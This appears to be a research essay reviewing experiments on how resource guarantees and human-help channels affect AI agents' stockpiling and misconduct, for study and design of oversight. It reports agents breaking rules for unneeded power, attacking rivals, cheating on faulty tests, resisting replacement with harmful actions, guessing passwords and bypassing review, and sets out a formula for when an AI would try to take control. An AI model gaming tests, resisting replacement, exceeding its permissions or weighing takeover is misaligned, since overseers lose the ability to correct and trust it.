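Reliable access on demand can replace some of the foresight an agent would otherwise need. Suppose an agent will need one of ten tools but can't tell which. To be safe, it would have to obtain all ten in advance, but with reliable access it can wait until it knows which one it needs and request only that. This inference from Levinstein and Rushing's argument suggests that a guarantee might reduce stockpiling even in an agent that isn't especially averse to risk. Less stockpiling would also leave fewer permissions for an attacker to misuse.

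A broad promise would work better here than a precise one, because an offer of 40 more units of compute doesn't help an agent that turns out to need a password. Levinstein and Rushing also point out that an agent can seek robustness without seizing resources. It might find people to trade with more useful, particularly if it has no physical presence.

Relying on a promise also takes computation, because the agent has to judge whether the provider will keep it. Suppose the task agent thinks its provider is equally likely to always deliver or never deliver. As before, holding the reserve reduces the value of success by a tenth. If the agent relies on the provider without checking, it has a 75 percent chance of success. If it holds the reserve, it is certain to succeed, but the reduced value makes this equivalent to a 90 percent chance of success without the reserve. If it could find out which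 kind of provider it had, it could expect the equivalent of a 95 percent chance.

Finding out whether the provider always delivers is therefore worth 5 percent of the value of success. If the effort of reading old logs and thinking about the provider's motives outweighs that gain, the agent should keep the reserve, even though there is a 50 percent chance that the provider always delivers and the reserve is unnecessary. A short, clear record that the agent can check quickly may reduce stockpiling more than a detailed one that takes an hour to read.

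Some agents may not weigh any of this up. Carlsmith notes that a language model capable of planning may still act on habits that worked in training rather than on a plan. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to value collecting keys as well as opening chests, and when they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Abundance didn't reduce its hoarding, because it wasn't collecting keys as a precaution against running out.

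Thorstad doubts that advanced language models would make such a crude mistake, since any of them can explain why ignoring the chests is foolish. But an agent can explain a mistake and still make it. In Dhoot and colleagues' experiments, some models learned to be cautious from multiple-choice gambles. When the researchers instead asked them to divide a budget however they liked, those models often still answered in the multiple-choice format and put the whole budget on the gamble.

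That is the closest thing in those experiments to a decision about saving, and the training format seems to have mattered more than the preference the training was supposed to teach. An agent that had learned to stockpile in a similar way might describe a guarantee accurately and still stockpile. Its developer would probably have to retrain it, because the habit never depended on the risk of shortage and a more reliable guarantee would not change it.

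## How language-model agents behave when resources are scarce or plentiful

Finding out whether a particular language model stockpiles as a precaution, out of habit or not at all requires observing its behavior. Several research groups have put language models into small simulated worlds where energy, time or stock can run out. Most of these experiments were designed to study survival and cooperation rather than saving, but they show what agents do when they have more than they need and when they have too little.

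### What agents do with plenty

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid with scattered energy sources. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays put, and it dies when it runs out. Agents can also share energy, kill other agents to take theirs, or use 150 units to reproduce. The instructions describe the world and the possible actions but don't give the agents a goal. The researchers used eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google across their experiments.

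In one version of the simulation, most of the energy lay in two rich patches, and no agent could reproduce once the population reached 60. When energy was abundant and the population had reached this limit, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini settled in the patches. Agents running on GPT-4o kept exploring, even though they also had enough energy. Settling is what we would expect from a satiable preference. Continued exploration isn't necessarily stockpiling, because moving uses twice as much energy as staying still, so an agent that explores and finds nothing runs down its energy faster.

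Two other results are closer to saving. A lone GPT-4.1 agent accumulated nearly 3,000 units of energy over 200 steps, though moving at every step would have used only 400. When GPT-4o-mini agents could reproduce freely in a world with plenty of energy, most did so soon after reaching 150 units, but a substantial minority built up much more first. This could be precaution, since an agent that reproduces with exactly 150 units has nothing left. But Masumori and Ikegami didn't vary how risky the world was, so we can't tell whether the larger reserves were a response to risk.

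Some agents break rules to get resources they don't need. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) had four copies of the same model try to survive for 13 turns. Each turn used one unit of an agent's power. An agent could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a power grid. They told the agents that the grid supplied human hospitals and homes, and that using it was forbidden. They ran 570 simulations with 11 models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3.

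In two of the three conditions, every agent started with enough power to last the whole game. Some models still tapped the grid, up to 36 times in a single simulation. That many taps would supply 360 units, while four agents need only 52 in total for all 13 turns. Precaution is a poor explanation for this, because the length of the game and the power used each turn were fixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B almost never tapped the grid in any condition. A guarantee of more power could therefore have reduced tapping very little in these two models, and it might not have reduced it much in the models that tapped most.

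Conflict can also be higher when resources are plentiful. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a larger world of 50 by 50 squares in which 20 agents, all running on the same DeepSeek model, look for food, have offspring and leave each other written notes. The researchers compared eight conditions, with five runs of each, and used Claude models to label the behaviour in the logs. The agents were most aggressive when food was abundant, with a count of 0.33 after adjusting for group size. They also fought over territory and asserted dominance most often in this condition.

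In the analysis of individual agents rather than groups, the abundant condition had the second-highest aggression, at 0.093. The highest was 0.12, in a condition where food was scarce and agents couldn't read each other's notes.

Agents in the abundant condition could also see the previous 20 steps, while those in the main condition could see only the previous one. A better comparison is with a condition that combined this longer memory with scarce food. Groups there were less aggressive than groups with abundant food, so memory alone doesn't explain the difference. The populations with scarce food also lasted longer, an average of 755 steps compared with 419.

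*TerraLingua* attributes the aggression to weaker survival pressure, which left agents freer to defend an area instead of cooperating. Another possible reason is that agents met more often when food was plentiful, so they had more chances to fight. The overall level of aggression also depends partly on the design, because each agent received personality scores, including one for dominance, partly to counteract language models' tendency to cooperate. These scores can't easily explain why abundance made a difference, since agents had them in the scarce conditions too.

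### What agents do when they run short

Masumori and Ikegami also placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy in the world. GPT-4o killed the other agent in 83 percent of trials, and two Gemini 2.5 models did so in 50 percent. GPT-4.1 and the two Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 percent of trials. Each model apparently had only six trials, so 83 percent means five out of six.

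In the power-grid game, scarcity led nearly half of the models to break the rule substantially more often. Other models failed to build even the small, legitimate reserve they needed. Even in the scarce condition, all four agents could have survived if each had drawn 2.5 units from the shared battery, which was allowed, but only about half of the agents that avoided the grid survived. A backstop might help agents like these, but they have no stockpile for it to reduce.

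*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) found that scarcity had mixed effects in a small economy of five open models, with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters each. The models earn energy by answering exam questions and use it for every token they generate. Larger models use more energy per token. At the standard settings, a 4-billion-parameter model uses 30 units per 1,000 tokens and a 9-billion-parameter model uses 45. A model that runs out stops working unless another donates energy to it.

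To create scarcity, Hansen and colleagues cut the number of questions available each round from 12 to 6. When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three smallest models survived all 30 rounds in both conditions. Under scarcity, the 8-billion-parameter model lasted 9 rounds on average, down from 14, but the 9-billion-parameter model lasted 7, up from 5. When the goal was to maximise the group's total energy, two of the small models did better under scarcity, earning about 1.3 units for each unit they spent, up from about 0.9. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a shorter list made good questions easier to spot. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each condition had only five runs and results differed widely between runs.

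Agents became slightly more cautious under scarcity, and several spent less energy per round and sat out more often. But we can't learn much about precaution from this, because the researchers instructed agents to maximise energy, which gave the agents a reason to keep earning however much they had. When the researchers removed the extra charge for larger models, no agent ran out of energy, yet agents still tried to earn more in at least 97 percent of their turns.

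Donations were a kind of informal backstop. In the basic version of the game, agents never donated when each was maximising its own energy. When they shared a goal, one model used 29 percent of its turns to donate, mostly to revive the two largest models. We can't tell whether the prospect of rescue made any agent less careful, because donating was voluntary and the agents' goal had also changed.

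Agents can also run short of turns, the steps they may take before a task ends. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, had pairs of agents work on separate tasks in a shared code repository. Sometimes one agent needed a change to a file that only the other could edit. Agents were supposed to send such requests to a reviewer, but the reviewer was unavailable for most tasks. The researchers counted how often the file's owner made the change for the other agent without review.

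Agents running on GPT-6-Luna did these favours on 86 percent of tasks with 15 turns per task, 43 percent with 8 turns, and none with 4 turns. Even with 4 turns, the owners completed 98 percent of their own tasks. When the researchers kept the 4-turn limit but told the owners to help if possible, the rate of favours rose to 87 percent, so 4 turns had been enough for a favour.

An agent that refused to help might have been saving turns as a precaution in case its own work went wrong, or it might just have put its own task first. If the researchers had guaranteed extra turns to any agent that ran out, agents that were saving turns as a precaution should have started helping again, which could have helped to tell the two motives apart. More favours would not necessarily be good, though, since they bypassed review and some of them broke other teams' software.

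The commerce simulation in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) is closer to ordinary business. Each run typically has four agents, which start with $500 each and operate competing vending machines for a simulated year. They buy stock, set prices and email each other. Li and colleagues analysed 2,583 of these emails from 20 runs with 13 models. They classed 12.6 percent as misaligned, meaning that the email contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. About two thirds of the misaligned emails contained false claims.

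Agents whose stock was in the lowest quarter for their run had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email. If an agent's usual chance were 12 percent, this would raise it to about 18 percent. But the link was weaker when other language models classified the emails.

| Who classified the emails | Odds ratio for low stock | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (main analysis) | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
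| Gemini | 1.36 | 0.94 to 1.97 |
| GPT | 1.31 | 0.90 to 1.92 |
| Only emails that all three flagged | 1.10 | 0.71 to 1.70 |

Only the first interval excludes 1, so the rest are compatible with no link at all. The result held in other checks, including one that counted an email as misaligned if at least two of the three models flagged it. It also held when Li and colleagues compared the same agent at different times, so the link isn't simply due to less honest agents managing their stock badly. Falling revenue was not clearly linked to misaligned emails.

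Low stock was not randomly assigned, so something else may have caused both the shortage and the emails. If the shortage did cause the emails, it could have done so in at least two ways. Agents may mislead others to get the goods they need, or they may be too busy with the shortage to check their facts. Guaranteed restocking would remove the reason for the deliberate falsehoods, but it would reduce the careless ones only if it left agents with less to manage.

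### Context anxiety

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed Claude Sonnet 4.5's habit of stopping early during real software work, so the habit is less likely to be role-play than the behaviour in these games. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, links to Cognition's account, *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, and identifies two habits that made the rebuilding necessary. The model summarised its work aggressively when its context window was nearly full, and it wrote its thoughts and observations into files.

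According to Cognition, Sonnet 4.5 was the first model aware of its own context window, and it made quicker decisions as it approached the limit (Fortune, 2025). It was also often wrong about where the limit was. *The model that learned to worry*, a later essay by fischerafael about Cognition's findings, says the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, giving precise but incorrect numbers.

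Cognition's *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reports that the new version improved planning by 18 percent and scores on complete tasks by 12 percent, so the behavior wasn't a sign of a weak model.

The model mainly responded to an expected shortage by rushing rather than hoarding. An agent that stops early leaves some of its context unused, but it can't save that context for later, because it is worthless once the task is over. The notes the model wrote to files are more like a reserve, since they preserve information it might otherwise lose. But Kellogg suspects that they came from training the model to work the way Anthropic's coding tool does. If so, the model might write them whether or not it expected to run out of context.

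Cognition's fix, a larger context window with a lower cap on use, changed only how much room the model seemed to have. Anthropic also provided some actual protection against running out by releasing two tools alongside Sonnet 4.5. One automatically clears old material as the window fills, and the other stores information outside it. But such protection can change an agent's expectations only if the agent knows about it and takes it into account.

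Newer models seem less prone to context anxiety. Anthropic reported that the habit had already faded by Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes Cognition now trusting a more recent model, Claude Fable 5, to work through the night. This is a customer story, not a test of context anxiety, but a model that regularly rushed to finish would be a poor choice for overnight work.

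### Having more now and being promised more later

These experiments mainly changed how much agents had, how much they could earn or how much they thought they had. They did not compare agents with the same resources but different guarantees of future resources. In the trials with two starving agents, for example, one agent decided to attack because "it may be the only way to survive". A believable promise of energy on the next turn would have given it another way to survive, even with only 20 units.

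A larger stock is a poor substitute for a guarantee in an experiment because the two can have opposite effects on saving. For example, the agent with logarithmic utility has 100 units of compute now and will receive either 100 or 20 in the next period. The guarantee is a free top-up that would raise the 20 to 60. The table shows how much the agent saves with its original stock and with twice as much.

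| Stock now | No guarantee | Free top-up to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 12 |
| 200 | 76 | 61 |

Doubling the stock makes the agent save much more, because it spreads the extra units over both periods. The guarantee makes it save less with either stock. Only a small part of the saving is precautionary, and both the larger stock and the guarantee reduce that part. Without the guarantee, precautionary saving is 9 units with the smaller stock and 6 with the larger one. With the guarantee, it is about 2 and 1 respectively. A researcher who saw only that richer agents held more compute might wrongly conclude that security encourages hoarding.

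### A two-by-two test

A better experiment would vary both the agent's starting supply and whether it is guaranteed more. Suppose an agent has a programming job that usually needs 60 units of compute but sometimes needs 100, and it can't tell in advance how many it will need. Researchers give it either 70 units, which may not be enough, or 120, which always will be. In half the runs at each level, the provider also guarantees to supply any missing units within a minute. The researchers assign runs to these four groups at random.

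The agent can obtain extra machines before starting work. Each machine should take a little time to set up, because an agent that loses nothing by taking more might do so even if its doubts are very small. Comparing the four groups could then help separate the possible motives.

| Reason for taking extra | 70 units, no guarantee | 70 units, guarantee | 120 units, no guarantee | 120 units, guarantee |
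|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution | Takes extra | Takes little | Takes little | Takes little |
| Independence, for this job only | Takes extra | Takes extra | Takes little | Takes little |
| Direct use | Takes extra | Takes extra | Takes extra | Takes extra |
| Habit | Takes extra | Takes extra | Takes extra | Takes extra |

An experiment that changed only the stock could not distinguish precaution from independence, because an agent with either motive takes less when it already has 120 units. Comparing the four groups cannot distinguish direct use from habit, but an agent with a direct use for the machines should put them to work, while one that collects them out of habit may leave them idle.

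The main outcome should be the number of units of compute an agent has obtained beyond its allowance just before it learns how long the job will be. Measuring later would mix up the reserve with what the job used. Suppose agents with an allowance of 70 units take 30 extra without the guarantee and 10 with it, while agents with an allowance of 120 take 8 and 6. The guarantee would then reduce stockpiling by 20 units when a shortage is possible and by 2 when it isn't. The 6 extra units that agents take when they have plenty and a guarantee are probably not a precaution against running out of compute.

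Researchers should count copied passwords and surplus permissions separately from stockpiled compute, because a promise of compute gives an agent no obvious reason to copy fewer passwords. If the agent did copy fewer, the promise might have made it more careful or obedient in general, instead of lowering its expectation of a shortage.

The agents also need a reason to believe the guarantee. A few practice jobs in which the provider visibly keeps its promise could give them one. The agents studied by Choudhury and colleagues remembered earlier tasks, and the first two seem to have influenced their later behaviour. DeepSeek agents did favours on 60 percent of later tasks when the first two involved safe requests, but on 42 percent when the obvious change in the first two would have broken another team's software. Agents without a guarantee should do the same practice jobs, with enough compute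 to finish, so that practice doesn't differ between the groups.

Role-play is a serious problem for this research because a language model that reads about energy, death and rival agents may continue the story as a character in a survival game would. When Masumori and Ikegami described the situation as a game, GPT-4o attacked in 17 percent of trials instead of 83 percent, though Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in half of them. With six trials per version, a change as large as GPT-4o's would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. The new test should use ordinary work, without survival language or assigned personalities. Researchers could run a second version that calls the same job a game, to see whether the wording changes the effect of the guarantee.

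Adding one instruction to help raised the favour rate from zero to 87 percent, about as much as the difference between 4 turns and 15. So the guarantee should state only what the provider will do, without telling the agent to relax, save or keep working. Agents in the other groups should read a statement of similar length and tone about something irrelevant, such as a guarantee of extra disk space for a job that uses hardly any. If the irrelevant statement reduced stockpiling just as much, the agents would be responding to a reassuring message rather than to the promise of compute.

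An agent may also behave better because it suspects a test. Fortune reported that Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated at least partly explained its test results. Random assignment helps if agents in every group are equally suspicious, but an unusually generous guarantee might itself look like part of a test. Researchers could check how often agents in each group mention being tested, though an agent may suspect a test without mentioning it. A stronger check would be to repeat the experiment during real work, with a provider that actually supplies the extra compute.

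The test would need far more runs than the trials with two starving agents. If the true share of agents with 70 units that take extra machines were 50 percent without the guarantee and 30 percent with it, researchers would need about 93 runs in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to spread the runs over many jobs and repeat the test with several models, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini behaved so differently in the same world.

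## Whether access to human help replaces acting alone

An AI agent with plenty of compute can still get stuck. The folder it needs to edit may be locked, or two of its instructions may contradict each other. More compute won't help, but a person could unlock the folder, decide which instruction matters more, or agree that the agent should stop.

Access to a person is therefore a backstop, though an unusual one. An agent can store compute and perhaps collect some approvals in advance, but it can't store a judgement about a problem that hasn't come up yet. The closest equivalent to self-insurance is acting alone, which could mean guessing what the person would want or getting around the lock. An agent that can count on help has less reason to do either.

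### When asking is worthwhile

Asking makes sense for an agent when:

chance of a useful answer × improvement it brings > cost of delay + chance of losing the job × value of keeping it

Suppose an agent values finishing a job at 100 points. It has a 50 percent chance of finishing alone and a 90 percent chance with a useful answer. If it asks a person for help, it expects a useful answer 70 percent of the time. Another 20 percent of the time, it expects no useful reply and carries on alone. In the remaining 10 percent, the person gives the job to another agent. Waiting subtracts 5 points in every case.

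The expected benefit of asking is 0.7 × 40, or 28 points. The expected loss is 10 points, with 5 from the delay and 0.1 × 50 from the risk of losing the job, so the agent should ask. If the risk of losing the job rose to 30 percent and the chance of a useful answer fell to 50 percent, the expected benefit and loss would both be 20 points, and the agent would have no reason to prefer asking.

An agent that only wants the job done, no matter who does it, loses nothing if an equally capable agent takes over. It should ask for help whenever the chance of a useful answer is above 12.5 percent. But if an agent only wants to pass a test and has a 90 percent chance of passing by cheating, a useful answer adds nothing, and it should never ask. Such an agent will seek even excellent help only if it also dislikes cheating or expects to get caught.

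Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, worked out when a small language model should hand a task to a stronger one. At the last step, it should do so if:

its own chance of success < the helper's chance of success − (cost of asking ÷ cost of failure)

If the helper succeeds 90 percent of the time, and the penalty is 5 for asking and 100 for failure, the model should hand over the task whenever its own chance of success is below 85 percent. Earlier in the task, the work saved by handing over also favours asking, while the chance that another step will show whether the model needs help favours waiting. Shaikh's helper never refuses, and the small model loses nothing by giving up the task.

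Shaikh also shows that the quality of these decisions depends on how accurately the model estimates its own chances of success. An overconfident agent will ask for help too rarely, however good the help is.

### Giving agents a way to stop

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for ordinary coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might require a function to return 4 while a test required 5. An agent could pass only by cheating, so its pass rate was also its cheating rate.

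On 349 tasks from real software projects, with tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time and o3 49 percent. The researchers had told the models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. But the setup required a fixed number of turns and kept reporting failed submissions, so an agent couldn't easily stop.

Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run by submitting a short phrase asking for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9 percent and o3's to 12 percent. The effect was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated about half the time without this option.

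Wording alone could have an equally large effect. On a separate set of 103 programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under loose instructions but only 1 percent when told to stop and explain any faulty tests. The same change cut o3's cheating rate from more than 85 percent to 33 percent.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested eight mostly newer models on 102 software repairs that were possible until the researchers broke something in the agent's environment, for example by making the source code read-only. In some cases only outside help could fix the problem. Agents could already end a run honestly by submitting their work as unverified. The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it.

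| When only outside help could fix the problem | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that continued to the step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Average actions after the agent had seen enough to know it was stuck | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included attempts to guess or read protected passwords, so the tool reduced one kind of unauthorised acquisition. But these agents were trying to access something they needed immediately. The experiment didn't measure whether agents collect passwords in case of a future lockout.

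Nobody came to help, because handing over the problem ended the run. An agent might still have expected someone to fix the problem later, so the lack of help doesn't rule out an insurance effect.

Models responded very differently to the tool. The share of runs that reached the step limit fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5 and 65 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two GPT-5.6 models never reached the limit even without the tool, but they stopped sooner with it. The smaller Qwen3-Coder model used the tool in only about 20 percent of the runs where it needed outside help.

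The tool also led to some unnecessary requests. In ten runs, agents handed over a problem that retrying would have fixed. Nine of these runs involved GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable problems fell from 70 to 64 percent.

### Separating the option from the instructions

Both experiments introduced new instructions along with the new option. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tried to separate their effects, using nine programming problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected correct answers. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each of five conditions, or 360 runs per condition.

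Some agents had a tool for reporting a problem to a human reviewer, some had a written policy against cheating, some had both, and others had only a brief instruction not to cheat. The table gives the share of runs in which agents cheated.

| What the researchers added | All eight models | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 11.1% | 24.4% |
| Brief instruction | 16.9% | 0% | 48.9% |
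| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 0% | 28.9% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | 0% | 31.1% |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 0% | 17.8% |

On average, the tool alone reduced cheating little more than a brief instruction did, and the written policy reduced it more than either. Combining the tool and the policy eliminated cheating in six of the eight models, but not in the two Gemini models. Each model had just 45 runs per condition, so some of the differences for individual models could be due to chance.

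The definition of cheating was also broad. Among runs with the tool, the policy, both or neither, 193 counted as cheating. In 70 of those, the agent had altered a test file but still submitted a correct solution.

Agents that used the tool almost never cheated. Of their 154 reports, 152 came from runs without cheating, and 153 correctly identified the fault. The tool didn't seem to encourage giving up, since agents solved about as many problems with the tool and policy as with neither. After filing a report, agents received only an automatic message that it was waiting for a reviewer and that they didn't need to keep trying.

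However, the tool's instructions told agents that reporting was always preferable to cheating, and Gomez acknowledges that the study can't separate the effect of having the tool from the effect of this advice. Agents with both the tool and the policy also read a sentence that the other groups didn't: "Escalating a task is not considered failing to complete it." This could have made reporting more attractive to an agent that wanted to avoid failure, or simply made the preferred choice more obvious.

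### Agents facing replacement

An earlier experiment by the same researcher found a stronger candidate for an insurance effect. Ten models played an AI agent that was about to be replaced and could take a harmful action to prevent it. Gomez reports that offering a channel for raising concerns reduced the average rate of harmful action from 38.73 percent to 1.21 percent.

The channel guaranteed a pause and an independent review, so it might appeal to an agent trying to avoid replacement. Even an agent that cared about nothing else would choose the review if it thought the review had a 50 percent chance of preventing its replacement and a harmful action had a 40 percent chance.

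But the channel may also have reminded the agent that its employer had a proper procedure for disagreements. Comparing it with a channel that accepted complaints but couldn't pause anything would help separate the two effects. If both worked equally well, the guarantee would probably not be the reason.

Repeating this experiment with newer Claude models might reveal little. The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer engage in this kind of misconduct in the company's tests. If they already behave well without a review channel, adding one can't improve the result.

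Models may also behave well because they recognise the test. The system card Anthropic published with Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports that the model often mentioned being tested in these scenarios, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real situation. Later work on Anthropic's alignment blog describes failures in other simulated settings, such as agents that altered records or hid a code change. A review channel would have more misconduct to prevent in those settings.

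### When agents don't ask

Agents don't always stop when they could. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude reached restricted data, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around the limits of one of its tools. Anthropic judged that the cases it found did minimal harm. According to a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum (2026), in most of them Claude couldn't complete the task as set and worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

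It isn't clear whether Claude could have asked a person for help in these cases. An agent can stop even without a help channel, so the cases are evidence that it may not stop when it could. They don't show that Claude would have ignored a person who was ready to answer. According to the same summary, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures, but people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

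Agents may also fail to ask because they misunderstand their situation. When Anthropic assessed separate cybersecurity incidents, it found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation may see no need for permission.

Other agents notice a problem but don't report it. In Gomez's study of faulty tests, agents could always mention a fault in their submitted answer. They expressed concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44 percent of runs, but in their submitted answers in only 12 percent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studied 20,111 agents on similarly impossible coding problems. Every agent could write "ABORT" and explain why, but cheating still emerged and spread.

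Agents may not ask for help even when it works. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues had software repair the environment after a valid request so that the agent could continue. The smaller Qwen3-Coder model made such a request in only 16.3 percent of the runs where it needed one. The researchers then had the software remind the model of the evidence that it was stuck and offer it a partly completed request form. The request rate rose to 42.5 percent, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 7.6 to 21.8 percent. The help itself was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the improvement.

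A request also has to contain enough information for someone to act on it. In the main experiment, another language model classified about a quarter of requests as needing further clarification, usually because the agent hadn't fully explained what it had already done or checked. In the earlier example, unclear requests would reduce the chance of a useful answer and make acting alone more attractive.

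### Why a help channel might work

A help channel could reduce misconduct because the agent expects a better outcome from asking than from acting alone. It could also signal what the developers want. Or it could just make a safe action easier to find, as the reminder seems to have done for Qwen3-Coder.

A change in behavior is an insurance effect only if it comes from expecting a better outcome. If households saved less because a government leaflet told them to spend, insurance would not be the cause. Similarly, an agent that reports a faulty test because its instructions praise reporting hasn't necessarily become more confident that someone will help.

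The explanation matters to a company deciding what help to provide. If agents respond to the quality of help, faster answers and a lower risk of losing the job should lead more of them to ask. If they respond only to a signal or a visible option, better help would still help them finish the job but would make little difference to how often they ask. In that case, a channel that nobody answered might keep agents from acting alone even after they had learned it was useless.

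Researchers could measure the insurance effect by giving every agent the same tool with the same description and varying only what happens when agents ask for help in practice tasks. One group would quickly get useful answers. A second would get only a friendly acknowledgement. In a third, 40 percent of requests would get a useful answer, but for another 40 percent the reviewer would give the job to another agent.

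The agent in the numerical example would ask for help in the first group and act alone in the other two. An agent that responded only to the wording or the presence of the tool would ask equally often in all three. Practice could teach agents that asking is welcome, so the replies in every group should be equally friendly.

Researchers could also count the passwords and permissions that agents collected before they ran into any obstacle. If agents with dependable help collected fewer, that would be evidence that human help reduces precautionary stockpiling as well as last-minute workarounds.

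## What developers have promised or proposed to give AI systems

Most of what developers have promised AI systems, or researchers have suggested they promise, is closer to a wage or an inheritance than to insurance. All three make a household more secure, but only insurance is a backstop in the strict sense, because it pays out in response to a loss. A wage is paid for work, and an inheritance makes the household richer whatever happens. For an AI agent, a promise of extra compute when a task runs over is a form of insurance, as is access to a person who will answer when the agent gets stuck.

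### Satisfying cheap preferences

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) that developers give AI systems nearly everything they want that takes little to provide, as long as nobody catches the systems undermining their developers' control. The proposal mainly concerns preferences that training creates by accident.

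The leading example is a desire for reward. In training, a grader scores a model's answers, and developers use this score, called the reward, to adjust the model. A model could learn to want the reward itself, not just to do the work that earns it. Researchers at OpenAI found signs of this in versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that left out safety training. For each version, they taught one copy that the grader favoured a certain coding style and the developers opposed it, and taught another copy the reverse. Later versions tended to side with the grader more than early ones did.

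Developers can sometimes satisfy an AI model's desire for reward easily. They can record a perfect score, and even calculate how that score would adjust the model, without changing the version people use. But if the model wants its rewards to shape the version that does the company's most important work, developers can satisfy it only by giving it influence over that work. Mallen counts this as an expensive preference, along with any wish to disable monitoring or hide mistakes.

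Mallen compares AI preferences that are easy to satisfy to hunger. A good person can be hungry, but almost anyone will lie or steal if there is no other way to eat, so stable societies try to ensure that people can get food honestly. Hunger can make a dog more obedient while its trainer controls the food, but a hungry dog is less likely to listen when it is out of sight or has found a spilled bag of biscuits. An AI doing research that people can't easily check is like the dog out of sight, so Mallen would rather satisfy its preferences than leave them unmet.

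A satisfied AI has less to gain from taking control, or from helping an outsider who offers it what it wants, and more to lose if its developers catch it. It also has a reason to reveal its odd preferences, since developers can't satisfy ones they don't know about. If it otherwise wants to help people, it may concentrate on doing the work well instead of impressing the grader. Mallen adds that keeping bargains with AI systems would set a good precedent with later ones, and that developers might have moral obligations to the AI anyway.

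### How much is enough

To find a sufficient payment, developers would give the AI a real task and a choice between a guaranteed payment, S, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, and a gamble. The gamble would have a 99 percent chance of the cheap outcome the AI wants most and a 1 percent chance of a neutral outcome, such as no payment. Developers would adjust S until the AI was indifferent between the two, and repeat this on different tasks until they could predict the right S for a new one. From then on, they would pay S whenever the AI appeared to cooperate.

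S depends on how satiable the preference is. Suppose an AI wants its developers to give money to charity, and they will give at most $1,000. If the AI values every dollar equally, S has to be $990. If it has constant absolute risk aversion with a coefficient of 0.1 per dollar, $46 is enough.

The 99 percent is what Mallen calls the satiation level, and it determines when the AI should keep cooperating. Let the AI's favourite cheap outcome be worth 1 to it and the neutral outcome 0. Cooperating is worth 0.99 if developers pay and 0 if they don't. Trying to take control is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An AI with only cheap preferences should therefore cooperate as long as:

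its estimated chance of successfully taking control < satiation level × its belief that developers will keep their word

If the AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance that developers will pay, the threshold is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. The table shows how the threshold changes.

| Satiation level | Certain that developers will pay | 90 percent sure | 50 percent sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
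| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

An AI that reliably gets only half of what it wants has reason to try to take control if its chance of success is above 50 percent. Giving it almost everything it wants raises that threshold to 99 percent, but only if it is certain that its developers will keep their promise. If it thinks they are only 50 percent likely to do so, the threshold cannot rise above 50 percent, however generous the offer.

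In the formula, failure is no worse than receiving nothing. In practice, an AI that failed might be retrained or deleted. If it disliked being retrained or deleted as much as it liked its favourite outcome, the threshold would rise from 0.89 to about 0.95.

This arrangement mainly rewards cooperation, because the AI receives S whether or not it is short of anything and loses it for misbehaving. But S doesn't depend on doing the task well, so it also insures the AI against a low score. That could reduce stockpiling without any promise of compute. If an agent keeps spare compute only because running out would lower its score, it doesn't need the reserve once its reward is safe.

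An AI that is guaranteed payment may have no reason to finish its task. It might give up after its code had failed the same tests ten times. Some people who commented on Mallen's draft thought it nearly certain that the AI would put in less effort, while others couldn't see why it would. Mallen suggests measuring any loss of effort before using the method widely, and also training the AI to work hard despite the guarantee. But that training might make the AI want more, so that small payments no longer satisfied it.

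### When satisfying an AI could backfire

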